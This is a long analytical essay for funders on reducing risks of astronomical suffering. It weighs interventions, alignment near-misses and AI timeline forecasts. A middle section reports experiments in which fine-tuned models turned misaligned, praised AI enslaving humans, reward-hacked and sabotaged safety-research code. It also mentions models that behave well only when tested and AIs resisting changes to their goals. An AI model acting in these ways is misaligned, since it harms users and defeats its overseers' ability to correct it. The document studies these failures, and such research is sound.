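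Screening for cruelty would also miss sincere fanatics, who are often ordinary people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, though it ranks them by deaths and many of the classifications are debatable. In its survey of 1,084 people, some respondents agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan agreed with all three, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Agreeing with a survey question is easy, and few of these people would ever act on their answers. But the results suggest that a test for sadism would miss much of the danger.

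### Institutions and international cooperation

People who care about powerless beings may always be a minority. DiGiovanni argues that they could still prevent a large share of incidental and natural s-risks if political systems encouraged compromise, because they could trade votes for the protections they care about most. The interventions include electoral reform, work to reduce polarisation, and diplomacy. If they succeed, they would create lasting institutions in which rivals bargain instead of fighting. Cooperation between countries would also slow technological races, and stable democracies would help address agential s-risks by making it harder for malevolent people to take power.

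Most of this takes decades. DiGiovanni thinks it is most useful if lock-in isn't coming soon or can't be prevented. The opportunity ends when one group becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

It is hard to tell whether political change does good or harm in the long run. Althaus and Baumann mention that the Second World War may have made the world more stable by leading to the United Nations. Conversely, a reform that looks good could backfire. The most likely way is that a stronger international authority becomes more worth capturing, and a malevolent leader who captures it controls far more than one country. Another drawback of promoting democracy is that many people already work on it.

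### AI governance aimed at suffering

AI governance means the laws, agreements and company rules that determine who builds AI and how. Ordinary governance work doesn't automatically reduce s-risks, because a company could be very good at preventing accidents and still have a cruel chief executive.

One reason for extra work on precautions against unlikely worst cases, according to DiGiovanni, is that companies racing to build the first general AI tend to neglect them. Such precautions don't improve the average performance that customers pay for. Companies that train their systems separately may also produce AIs that have incompatible ideas of a fair bargain or can't check each other's intentions, which could lead to conflict. Better coordination between companies would reduce both the neglect and the risk of conflict. Stronger security would make it harder for malevolent outsiders to steal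 a system, and internal checks would limit what one person inside the company could order it to do.

These measures address agential s-risks most directly. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that AI-related measures, including controlling the supply of computing power and safeguarding against coups that use AI, probably have more leverage than general political ones. An AI that faithfully obeys a fanatic could be worse than one that no one controls.

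A company can improve its security within months, while a treaty may take many years. The opportunity closes when one company or government has a lead that nobody else can check. The most plausible backfire is a concentration of power. Keeping the most capable systems in a few well-guarded companies protects them from thieves but gives more power to whoever runs those companies. A funder who supports security should therefore also ask for internal checks.

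### Research and field building

If nothing can reduce s-risks directly today, the funder can prepare future researchers, who will know more about specific dangers but have less time to act. DiGiovanni therefore suggests writing down what is already known, studying fields such as game theory and history, and establishing cooperative norms. Courses and fellowships are meant to produce more researchers, who can continue the research and advise decision-makers when a danger becomes visible. In principle, this addresses every type of s-risk.

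The delays add up. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes two years to train a researcher, three for them to produce useful results, and two to persuade anyone to act on those results. The total is seven years, so the work achieves nothing if the closing date is five years away. Hiring someone already trained would cut the delay to five years, which might be just in time.

A larger field could also lead more people to make the same mistake. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic plan* warns that people tend to settle on one focus area too early and ignore the alternatives. Progress is also hard to measure. A funder could count graduates, but Ajantaival cautions against optimising a measure like that so much that it replaces the real goal.

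### Targeted and broad work

Targeted work is meant to block a particular path to suffering, such as a malevolent group stealing an AI system. Broad work is meant to reduce factors that underlie many paths, including some nobody has thought of yet. Most projects fall between the two.

Targeted work changes fewer variables, so it has fewer ways to cause harm by accident, and researchers can study those variables more closely. But it depends on a particular model of the future. If the model leaves out something crucial, the project may do nothing, and such models tend to make projects look more effective than they are. DiGiovanni says it is unclear whether broad or targeted work is better under deep uncertainty. He suggests favouring broad work if specific scenarios seem too speculative, long-term predictions seem hopeless, and you can limit the risk of backfiring in some other way.

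Ajantaival defends broad work by comparing it to exercise, which doctors can recommend without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. He expects the risk factors for s-risks to multiply each other's effects, so that the worst futures combine several of them. He concludes that we should keep them all fairly low instead of trying to eliminate one.

That conclusion also assumes that it gets harder to keep reducing the same risk factor. Suppose there are three factors, each at level 4, and the danger is their product, 64. If every one-level cut costs the same, concentrating the effort on one factor is better. Cutting one factor from 4 to 1 reduces the danger to 16, while cutting all three from 4 to 3 reduces it only to 27. Now suppose the first cut to a factor costs one unit of money and the second costs two. Three units can then either take one factor down to 2, leaving a danger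 of 32, or take all three down to 3, leaving 27, so spreading the effort is better. Further cuts probably do get harder for most social problems, but a cheap and complete fix for one factor would still be worth taking.

### What organisations now fund and do

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity, has moved towards targeted work on AI. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it gave general community building a lower priority after staff left and settled on two research agendas. One studies how language models acquire undesirable personas, meaning consistent patterns of character. The other promotes safe Pareto improvements, which are ways for AI systems to bargain that leave every side at least as well off as their default way of bargaining would.

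The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announced that the Center would narrow its persona research further, to malevolent personas. Althaus was at the Center when he co-wrote the 2020 proposals about malevolent people, so its concern with malevolence has extended from human leaders to AI models. The Center has also resumed field building in a more specialised form. Its summer fellowship grew from four people in 2025 to eight in 2026, six of them working on personas. Because staff shortages were holding back its work on bargaining, the Center also scheduled a four-week course for August 2026, partly to find people to hire.

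In 2025 the organisation studied when promoting safe Pareto improvements might backfire by undermining them. It also planned further research on when its own interventions would be safe to carry out.

The Center for Reducing Suffering takes nearly the opposite approach. It remains agnostic about how best to influence advanced AI and aims to build capacity over long timescales, much as some philanthropists invest their money now to spend it later. Its research covers suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and how to prioritise between causes. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set out plans for an introductory fellowship, more outreach and a book in 2026. This strategy suits the thirty-year scenario much better than the three-year one.

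Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill's essay on lock-in, works on problems that overlap with s-risks. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) includes plans to help AI companies adopt safeguards against power grabs and to study how governments should manage the settlement of space.

The s-risk organisations are small. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for its 2026 budget, and the Center for Reducing Suffering sought $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists several institutional donors, including Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), while the Center for Reducing Suffering has relied entirely on individuals. At this scale, a single grant can determine whether a project exists. The funder should still ask each organisation what it would do without the money,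 because a grant that another donor would have made fails the contingency test.

### The options side by side

The table leaves out work on what AI systems aim for, which needs a closer look of its own.

| Option | Rough time to payoff | How it could achieve nothing | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms against causing mass suffering | 1–2 years inside AI companies; decades among the public | Opponents promote the opposite view and cancel it out | Converts pursue the goal recklessly |
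| Wider moral concern for animals and digital minds | 1–2 years inside AI companies; decades among the public | Concern would have widened anyway, or never reaches unfamiliar minds | People create many more minds, some of them miserable; near misses become worse |
| Keeping malevolent people from power | 3–10 years for better questionnaires and hiring rules; longer for brain-based tests | Dangerous people pass the tests, or fanatics without dark traits take power | Governments use the tests against opponents |
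| Institutions and international cooperation | Decades | Lock-in comes first, or other funders would have paid for the same work | A malevolent leader captures a stronger authority |
| AI governance aimed at suffering | Months for company security; many years for treaties | One developer gains a lead that nobody can check | Control becomes concentrated in a few companies |
| Research and field building | About 5–10 years | The closing date comes before anyone uses the results | A larger field commits to the wrong priority |

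## Judge work that shapes what AI systems aim for

The funder's remaining option is to pay for work on what AI systems aim for. Most of this work is alignment research, and most alignment researchers want to keep AI from killing or overruling people. A downside-focused funder would instead ask them whether expected suffering goes down if developers get better at giving an AI the objectives they intend.

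### Why an AI that cares would cause less suffering

Sotala and Gloor start from the idea that pain probably evolved because it is a simple way to steer behaviour. An indifferent AI might steer its worker machines in the same way. People evolved empathy because they had to live with one another, but an AI that answers to nobody has no such need.

An AI's workers might suffer without ever being happy. On one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses, as fear makes an animal run, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, through which an individual builds skills, friendships and resources. If so, an AI that wants obedient workers would find fear useful but have very little reason to give them joy.

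An AI that cared about suffering would give up some efficiency to avoid it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot controller that suffers works 1% faster than one that feels nothing. An indifferent AI would pick the faster controller, but even mild concern would be enough to change that choice. So a little concern could prevent a lot of suffering wherever the humane alternative loses little efficiency. A powerful AI that cared could also stop others from causing suffering.

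Some humane-sounding objectives wouldn't achieve this. An AI that cares only about humans would treat all other minds the way an indifferent AI would. Sotala and Gloor also worry about a strict classical utilitarian AI. By one estimate, 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space, so such an AI might build robots that suffer rather than take the time to design ones that don't.

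All of this assumes that machines can suffer without anyone intending it. Two commenters on the forum post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* disagreed about this. One guessed that developers won't create minds that matter morally unless they try to, because a system that can already reason and rewrite itself gains nothing from pain. The other replied that AIs competing for resources would be in a situation much like evolution, and gave some moral weight to any computation structured like an agent. If the first commenter is right, an indifferent AI would cause little suffering, and reducing suffering would be a much weaker reason to work on alignment.

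### How a near miss could be worse

Brian Tomasik, who writes about s-risks on his website Reducing Suffering, gives two examples of near misses. In the first, which he calls SignFlip, developers build an AI to maximise V, a formula that perfectly scores every possible future by human values. Then a cosmic ray hits the hardware and turns V into −V. The AI now aims for the future that humans would score lowest, so it fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, and the result is worse the more accurate V was.

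Tomasik calls this a toy example, but people do make this kind of error. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake security warning. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it, and one of them, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into the account, a harm that a reply of pure gibberish would not have caused.

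In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It creates vast numbers of creatures with something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Each mind would suffer far less than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering, but these minds could fill the reachable universe.

The two examples call for opposite precautions. An AI that valued only happiness would be fairly safe in the first example, because its inverted goal would be to prevent happiness, which doesn't require torturing anyone. It would be dangerous in the second, because it would try to create as many minds as it could. An AI that cared only about reducing suffering would be safest in the second example, because it would have no reason to fill space with minds, but in the first its inverted goal would lead it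 to torture. A funder has to decide which error is more likely before picking the safest values.

Sotala and Gloor describe another route, in which an AI that learns values from human history might learn some that we are glad to have left behind. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it could cause "lascivious" dreams, which they thought mattered more than the pain. An AI that gave such views too much weight could produce a future that is faithful to human values in many respects but still full of suffering.

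### The one-in-a-million threshold

SignFlip matters even at a very low probability because there is little suffering compared with what is physically possible. If an AI's goal of reducing suffering were inverted, it could add far more suffering than it could otherwise have removed. Someone who wants more paperclips has little to fear from an inverted goal, because the future will contain few paperclips for the AI to eliminate anyway.

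Tomasik puts rough numbers on this. Let M be the most suffering that anyone could create in the reachable universe, and suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of that. Suppose also that an AI with concern for suffering removes all of it if the AI works as intended, and creates M if its objective flips, which happens with probability q. Then expected suffering is

without concern: 0.000001 × M

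with concern: q × M + (1 − q) × 0 = q × M

The second amount is larger whenever q is above one in a million. On these assumptions, giving the AI concern for suffering does more harm than good unless its makers keep the chance of a flip below that.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is bad. He suspects that such concern is quite positive among people who might research these problems. He is less sure that anyone should write it explicitly into an AI's objectives.

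The threshold depends heavily on the premises. Let f be the default suffering as a share of M, s the share of that suffering that a working AI would remove, and m the share of M that a flipped AI would create. For small probabilities, concern does harm when q exceeds about s × f ÷ m. The table changes one premise at a time, using invented values.

| Premise changed | Concern does harm if a flip is likelier than |
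|---|---|
| None (Tomasik's figures) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The default future holds a ten-thousandth of the maximum | 1 in 10,000 |
| A flipped AI creates only a thousandth of the maximum | 1 in 1,000 |
| A working AI removes only a tenth of the default suffering | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Nobody knows any of these quantities to within a factor of a hundred, so a funder can't use the calculation to decide whether to support a project. It is still useful for working out which premises to examine.

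The calculation assumes that a flip can only cause torment if somebody has given the AI concern for suffering. But AI companies already train their systems on human preferences, and most people hate pain, so flipping such a system could already be terrible. Tomasik points out that classical utilitarianism and the view that only suffering counts have the same worst possible future. So giving extra weight to suffering in an AI that will have human values anyway changes little about what a flipped version would do. The calculation is a better argument against giving detailed human values to an AI that would otherwise have none.

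Developers can also guard against sign errors. Tomasik mentions memory that corrects its own errors, sanity checks, and separate teams that each specify the objective. Suppose one project in a thousand contains a flip, and three independent checks each miss a flip one time in ten. A flip then gets through in one project in a million. But if all three teams work from the same mistaken document, their checks may fail together. If that happens in one flipped project out of twenty, the figure becomes one in 20,000. (These numbers are invented too.)

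A sign error would usually make the AI useless as well, which lowers q further. If the error reverses every step of the learning process, the system learns nothing. If it reverses only the goal, developers will probably notice that their product does the opposite of what they asked, and shut it down. A catastrophe requires an error that reverses the AI's goal, leaves its ability to plan intact, and stays hidden until nobody can stop the AI. An error that occurs after release is more worrying because the AI has already learned to plan by then.

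The remaining premise is f, which depends heavily on how much suffering an indifferent AI would cause. Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall. An AI that creates misconfigured minds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while an indifferent AI would simulate them whenever that was useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient beings than a perfectly obedient AI would. He thinks SignFlip and its more realistic variants could be bad enough to outweigh these considerations even if they are very unlikely, but he doesn't know enough to be confident.

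### More research can raise the risk before it lowers it

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between. A near miss would be very unlikely if nobody did alignment research, because AI would end up with objectives unrelated to human values, and impossible if alignment research were perfect. The risk is highest at some amount of research between these extremes.

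A simple model shows why. Let a be the probability that training gets an AI's objectives close to human values, and b the probability that, if they are close, the details are right too. The probability of a near miss is a × (1 − b). The values here are invented.

| Amount of alignment research | a | b | Chance of a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 36% |
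| A great deal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9% |

Going from little research to a moderate amount doubles the risk, and going further cuts it to a quarter. Whether an extra grant helps depends on where the world is now, which nobody knows because nobody has measured a or b for an AI powerful enough to matter. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and companies then adjust them to suit human preferences, so a may already be fairly high. This is weak evidence, because a model that talks fluently about human values may not be guided by them. But if a is already fairly high, most further research will act mainly on b and reduce the risk.

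In the model, research that raises b without raising a lowers the risk wherever the world is on the curve. Tomasik similarly concludes that someone worried about near misses should fund research on avoiding them instead of trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

The curve leaves out every other source of suffering, including indifferent AI, so even if more research raised the risk of a near miss, it could still reduce total suffering.

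### The dispute over whether near misses are likely

One commenter on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* thought that if humanity avoids extinction, the most likely outcome is a single dominant AI that is a near miss and creates large amounts of suffering. A sceptic replied that when alignment fails, the AI usually either pursues a stand-in for the real goal, such as keeping its reward signal switched on, or is taken over by an unintended goal-seeking process that developed inside it during training. Either way, the sceptic argued, the AI would probably leave no people in the universe, because "person" is a complicated concept and neither kind of goal is tied to it.

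The sceptic then used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to argue that if people survive, the AI is probably aligned, because an aligned AI always keeps people alive and a misaligned one rarely does. The first commenter answered that full alignment is a tiny target surrounded by a wide region in which the AI keeps people alive but deprives them of something that makes life good.

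| | Sceptic | First commenter |
|---|---|---|
| AI is fully aligned | 30% | 1% |
| People survive if it isn't | 5% | 30% |
| People survive under a misaligned AI | 3.5% | 29.7% |
| AI is misaligned, given that people survive | 10% | 97% |

The two agree on the arithmetic but disagree about the first two rows, and neither offered much evidence for their entries there. The sceptic has a good point about AIs that pursue a crude stand-in. But a system that has learned human concepts from human writing may be more likely to end up with distorted human values than with a goal unrelated to people.

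The third row matters most to the funder, who wants to know how often a bad outcome happens at all. Even the sceptic's 3.5% is far above one in a million. But most of those futures would be nothing like SignFlip. A life without some important freedom may be bad, but it involves only a tiny fraction of the worst suffering possible. The argument is also about human survival, while many of the minds that could suffer under AI wouldn't be human.

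### What training has produced so far

In 2019, a bug at OpenAI flipped a language model's objective and trained it to produce the text people rated worst, while leaving it able to write fluently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the incident. The researchers rewarded the model for text that people liked, and a second term in the training kept its writing close to normal English. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the second term, so the writing stayed fluent. Human raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished.

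More recent experiments show that training can make a model malicious without a sign error. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

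Other groups soon found the same effect elsewhere. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) covers several families of open models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a very small model with half a billion parameters. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and also began to sabotage code meant for safety research, in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour.

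These results show that a model that has learned what people value can begin to act against those values after a small, apparently unrelated change, and still be competent. That makes the accidentally malicious AI in the near-miss story more likely than the cosmic-ray example suggests. DiGiovanni also mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose vengeful remarks in 2023 may have imitated the human writing it learned from.

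The experiments provide much less evidence about s-risks. Researchers chose questions that brought out bad answers, and most answers were still harmless. None of the models held on to a cruel goal for years or had the power to act on one, and nobody knows whether any of them could cause suffering in other minds. The change is also easy to undo at present. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports that retraining on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Developers could not use this remedy after lock-in, when they can no longer retrain the system.

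### General alignment research or something narrower

Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment research, because most people don't want astronomical suffering and an AI that shares their values would try to prevent it. DiGiovanni thinks alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks. An AI with typical human values might spread sentient life through space without doing much about the suffering in it, better alignment techniques would also help a malevolent person control a powerful AI, and near misses add a further risk. One suffering-focused estimate is that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers ignore the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them.

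The last view seems the most reasonable. AI companies will work on alignment whatever the funder does, since they want products that follow instructions. A small s-risk budget would hardly change the total amount of alignment work, but it could change how much attention the worst failures get. Sotala and Gloor also note that building an AI that avoids creating mass suffering should be much easier than building one that gets every detail of human values right.

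### Keep objectives far from their worst inversion

A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an AI whose outcome is worse than everyone dying quickly. Yudkowsky argues in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that an AI's design should be very different from any design that would pose such a risk, so that no single error could turn it into one. An AI powerful enough to save the world will always be close in design to one that could destroy it, but it doesn't have to be close to one that wants to torture people.

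One idea is to give the AI a decoy by telling it that the worst possible outcome is for someone to write a certain meaningless string on paper. If the AI's objective flips, it fills the universe with paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because an AI that can modify itself would realise that nobody would write the string if its objectives didn't mention it, and so would remove the decoy from its successor.

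He prefers never to give an early AI a full description of human values. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators hadn't approved. People who label training examples would mark both death and fates worse than death as "bad", so that the AI's goal doesn't distinguish the worst fates. If its objective then flipped, it wouldn't aim for those fates in particular.

Developers would have to adopt this before they choose the AI's training goals, because removing knowledge from a finished system is much harder. That is also its main weakness today. Yudkowsky's page dates from 2017, and companies now start from models already trained on vast amounts of writing about human cruelty. The 2025 experiments suggest that a model can turn malicious by drawing on knowledge it already has, even if nobody wrote a formula for human values that could flip. Developers probably can't keep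 such knowledge out of the AI, though they can still keep it out of the AI's goals. Another drawback of separation is that an AI that can't distinguish death from torture can't choose the lesser evil.

A related precaution is to build AI that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. This gives them more time to notice any kind of flaw, but it doesn't help if the operators are cruel.

### Train against spite and vengefulness

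DiGiovanni warns that training could favour a preference for harming others, much as evolution did in humans. Suppose an AI in a competitive training game can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. This is a bad move if training rewards each AI for its own points, but if training rewards finishing ahead, the AI gains 2 points relative to its rival. An AI that makes this move thousands of times may come to value its rival's losses for their own sake. Vengefulness can also be an advantage, because rivals are less likely to cheat an AI that is known to retaliate however much it loses by doing so.

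Researchers can look for training set-ups that reward these traits and change them, for example by scoring an AI on its own results instead of its lead over others. They can also remove vengeful examples from the training data and test whether a model will accept a loss to hurt someone when it gains nothing from doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on malevolent personas has a similar aim.

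Developers need to do this work during training, or at the latest before an AI can resist changes to its goals, and repeat it for each new model. The main weakness is that a willingness to retaliate is sometimes useful. If one company's AI never punishes cheating and its rivals' AIs take advantage, the company may restore that willingness. Tests are unreliable because an AI might behave well only when it suspects a test. Nobody has shown that current training methods select for spite, so the work could turn out to be unnecessary.

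### Use surrogate goals to redirect threats

An AI that cares about suffering gives others a way to blackmail it. Sotala and Gloor run into this problem with their proposal for a fallback goal, a simple goal that takes over if an AI's main goal fails a safety check. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering and several powerful AIs existed, another AI could threaten to create suffering unless the first gave way, and might carry out the threat if the first refused.

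A surrogate goal is meant to redirect such threats towards something harmless. Developers train the AI to want to avoid an extra outcome that nobody else minds, such as the existence of a particular kind of metal sphere, and to respond to threats involving spheres exactly as it would have responded to threats of suffering. A blackmailer can then expect to gain as much by threatening to make spheres, and carrying out that threat would produce spheres instead of suffering.

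Suppose rivals make 100 threats and carry out 5% of them, and each one they carry out causes 1,000 units of suffering. Without a surrogate goal, the total is 5,000 units. If a surrogate goal redirects 80 of the threats to spheres, the rivals carry out only one of the remaining 20, and the total falls to 1,000.

The AI needs its surrogate goal before it first bargains with another powerful agent, and other agents must be able to check that it has one. This could fail in several ways. A blackmailer who doubts that the AI cares about spheres will go back to threatening to cause suffering. The AI may delete the surrogate goal for the same reason that Yudkowsky's AI deletes its decoy. If the AI gives in more readily when spheres are at stake, it will attract more threats. If no AI ever faces serious blackmail, the work achieves nothing.

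### Reduce conflict between AI systems

AIs that misjudge each other, or have different ideas of a fair bargain, can end up in a conflict that both wanted to avoid. Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units of resources. One insists on 60 because it contributed more, and the other insists on 50 because it believes in equal shares. Their demands add up to 110, so if neither can back down, they won't reach a deal. If they had agreed beforehand to split the difference, they would have got 55 and 45, which both might prefer to a fight.

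Researchers in cooperative AI look for rules like this that AIs would have good reason to adopt. Some study how AIs could reveal information that prevents a miscalculation. Others study AIs that can read each other's code and cooperate only if the other will too. DiGiovanni also describes research on AIs that reason alike, each of which can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the others will cooperate.

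Developers need to adopt these rules before their AIs control large resources or make commitments they can't withdraw. At least two developers must do so, which makes this work harder than the other three kinds. The work also does little if a single AI ends up in control. Very capable AIs might work out the same rules themselves, and the research would then change nothing unless they had already made a commitment that blocks agreement. Tools that make promises believable also make threats believable, so some of this research could help blackmailers.

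### Questions to ask about a proposed alignment project

1. What will the AI aim for if the funder does nothing? If developers would have given it the same objectives anyway, the project has little effect on suffering in either direction.
2. Does the project bring an AI's objectives closer to human values, or does it prevent errors in objectives that are already close? Preventing errors is likely to reduce suffering. Bringing them closer could do either, depending on where the world is on Tomasik's curve.
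3. If the finished AI did the exact opposite of what its makers wanted, would it be useless, indifferent or cruel? A project that makes a cruel result more likely needs a convincing account of how someone would notice in time.
4. Whose suffering would the AI count? If it ignores some minds that can suffer, the project will do nothing for them and may lead to many more of them.
5. What could a cruel person do with the same technique? A method that makes an AI obey whoever holds it may increase suffering unless the project also limits who that can be.
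6. Could anyone gain by threatening what the AI cares about? If so, the project should include some protection against blackmail.
7. Who has to adopt the result, and by when? If it would reach developers only after they have fixed the AI's objectives, it will probably make no difference.

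## Turn AI forecasts into weighted scenarios

Most alignment projects help only if developers adopt the results in time, so the funder needs to know how much time there is. An AGI forecast doesn't show this directly, because each intervention has its own deadline, which may fall well before or well after the forecast date for AGI.

### Start from closing dates

Suppose that in year 5 a company finishes an AI that can run all the company's research, and this AI then designs every later system. The company chose the AI's training methods a year earlier, so the closing date for research on how to avoid training spite into AI systems is year 4. If that research takes two years to produce something the company can use, someone has to start it by year 2.

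A campaign for laws to protect digital minds might have much longer. Suppose the same AI obeys the law, and governments keep revising the law until year 20, when they make it permanent. A campaign that takes 12 years could then start as late as year 8. These dates are invented, but the calculation is the same for any project:

latest useful start = closing date − time to results.

The AI event comes in year 5 for both projects, yet their closing dates are 16 years apart.

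Both closing dates are uncertain. If the company can still retrain its AI after release, the research on spite has more time. The campaign has less time if someone uses AI to seize power, if AI-written propaganda makes people much harder to persuade, or if governments hand control to an AI with hastily chosen values. Each closing date therefore needs a probability distribution, as an AI timeline does.

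*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several events that people mean when they discuss timelines, including AI taking over AI research, visible AI takeover, human extinction and a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is the closest of these to a closing date, although one project may become useless years before another.

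### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. It counts an AI as an Automated Coder once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

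In August the AI Futures Project added a simpler way to estimate the date. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Subtracting 1 leaves the part that comes from AI, and the method assumes that this part doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The AI part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

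log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. If the doubling time were ten months, it would arrive in early 2030. Kokotajlo's five months rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who he thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Another forecaster on the team, Brendan Halstead, allowed for things the full model might miss by cutting its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. He also cut its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

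These forecasts were out of date within three months. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, released a report on AI development at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

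Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. In August, even the fastest version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November.

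The case for 2027 is serious but hard to check. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam points to data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. In that data, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the well-known trend lines predicted. If real research is that much messier than benchmark tasks, full automation could take years longer.

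Researchers outside this circle have given much later dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the latest AI Impacts survey, which came out in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date was 2059 in the 2022 survey from the same series, which produced the figure DiGiovanni cited. The new answers date from December 2024, before much of the recent progress, and only 10% of invited researchers replied. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

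| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Halstead) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
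| AI Impacts survey, answers from December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, answers from December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AGI, by its demanding definition | Median of 2050 |

### How much of the disagreement is real

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see why automating every occupation would take another half-century. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording may explain part of it. If a funder saw only one of the dates, their impression of what AI researchers expect would depend heavily on which one it was.

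Forecast dates also depend on whether the forecast assumes a deliberate slowdown. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down should therefore expect later dates than these.

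Forecasters can disagree even when they define the event the same way. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition and the same model, but their medians were two years apart. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed the gap partly to different parameter values and partly to intuition about how far current progress in coding will go.

The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group then shortened its timelines in April and again in November. A funder who had rebuilt the whole budget after each update would have reversed course within months.

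### Define three scenarios

Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends testing plans against several possible futures and using forecasts to judge which are likeliest. This works only if there are few enough futures to think through. One study it reviews started with 14 features of the future, such as who leads in AI and how fast AI improves, which could combine in more than 15 million ways.

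Three scenarios are enough here. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For a funder who wants to influence what AI systems aim for, it is more useful to ask when their objectives become fixed:

- **Short:** the objectives of the decisive AI systems become fixed within 3 years.
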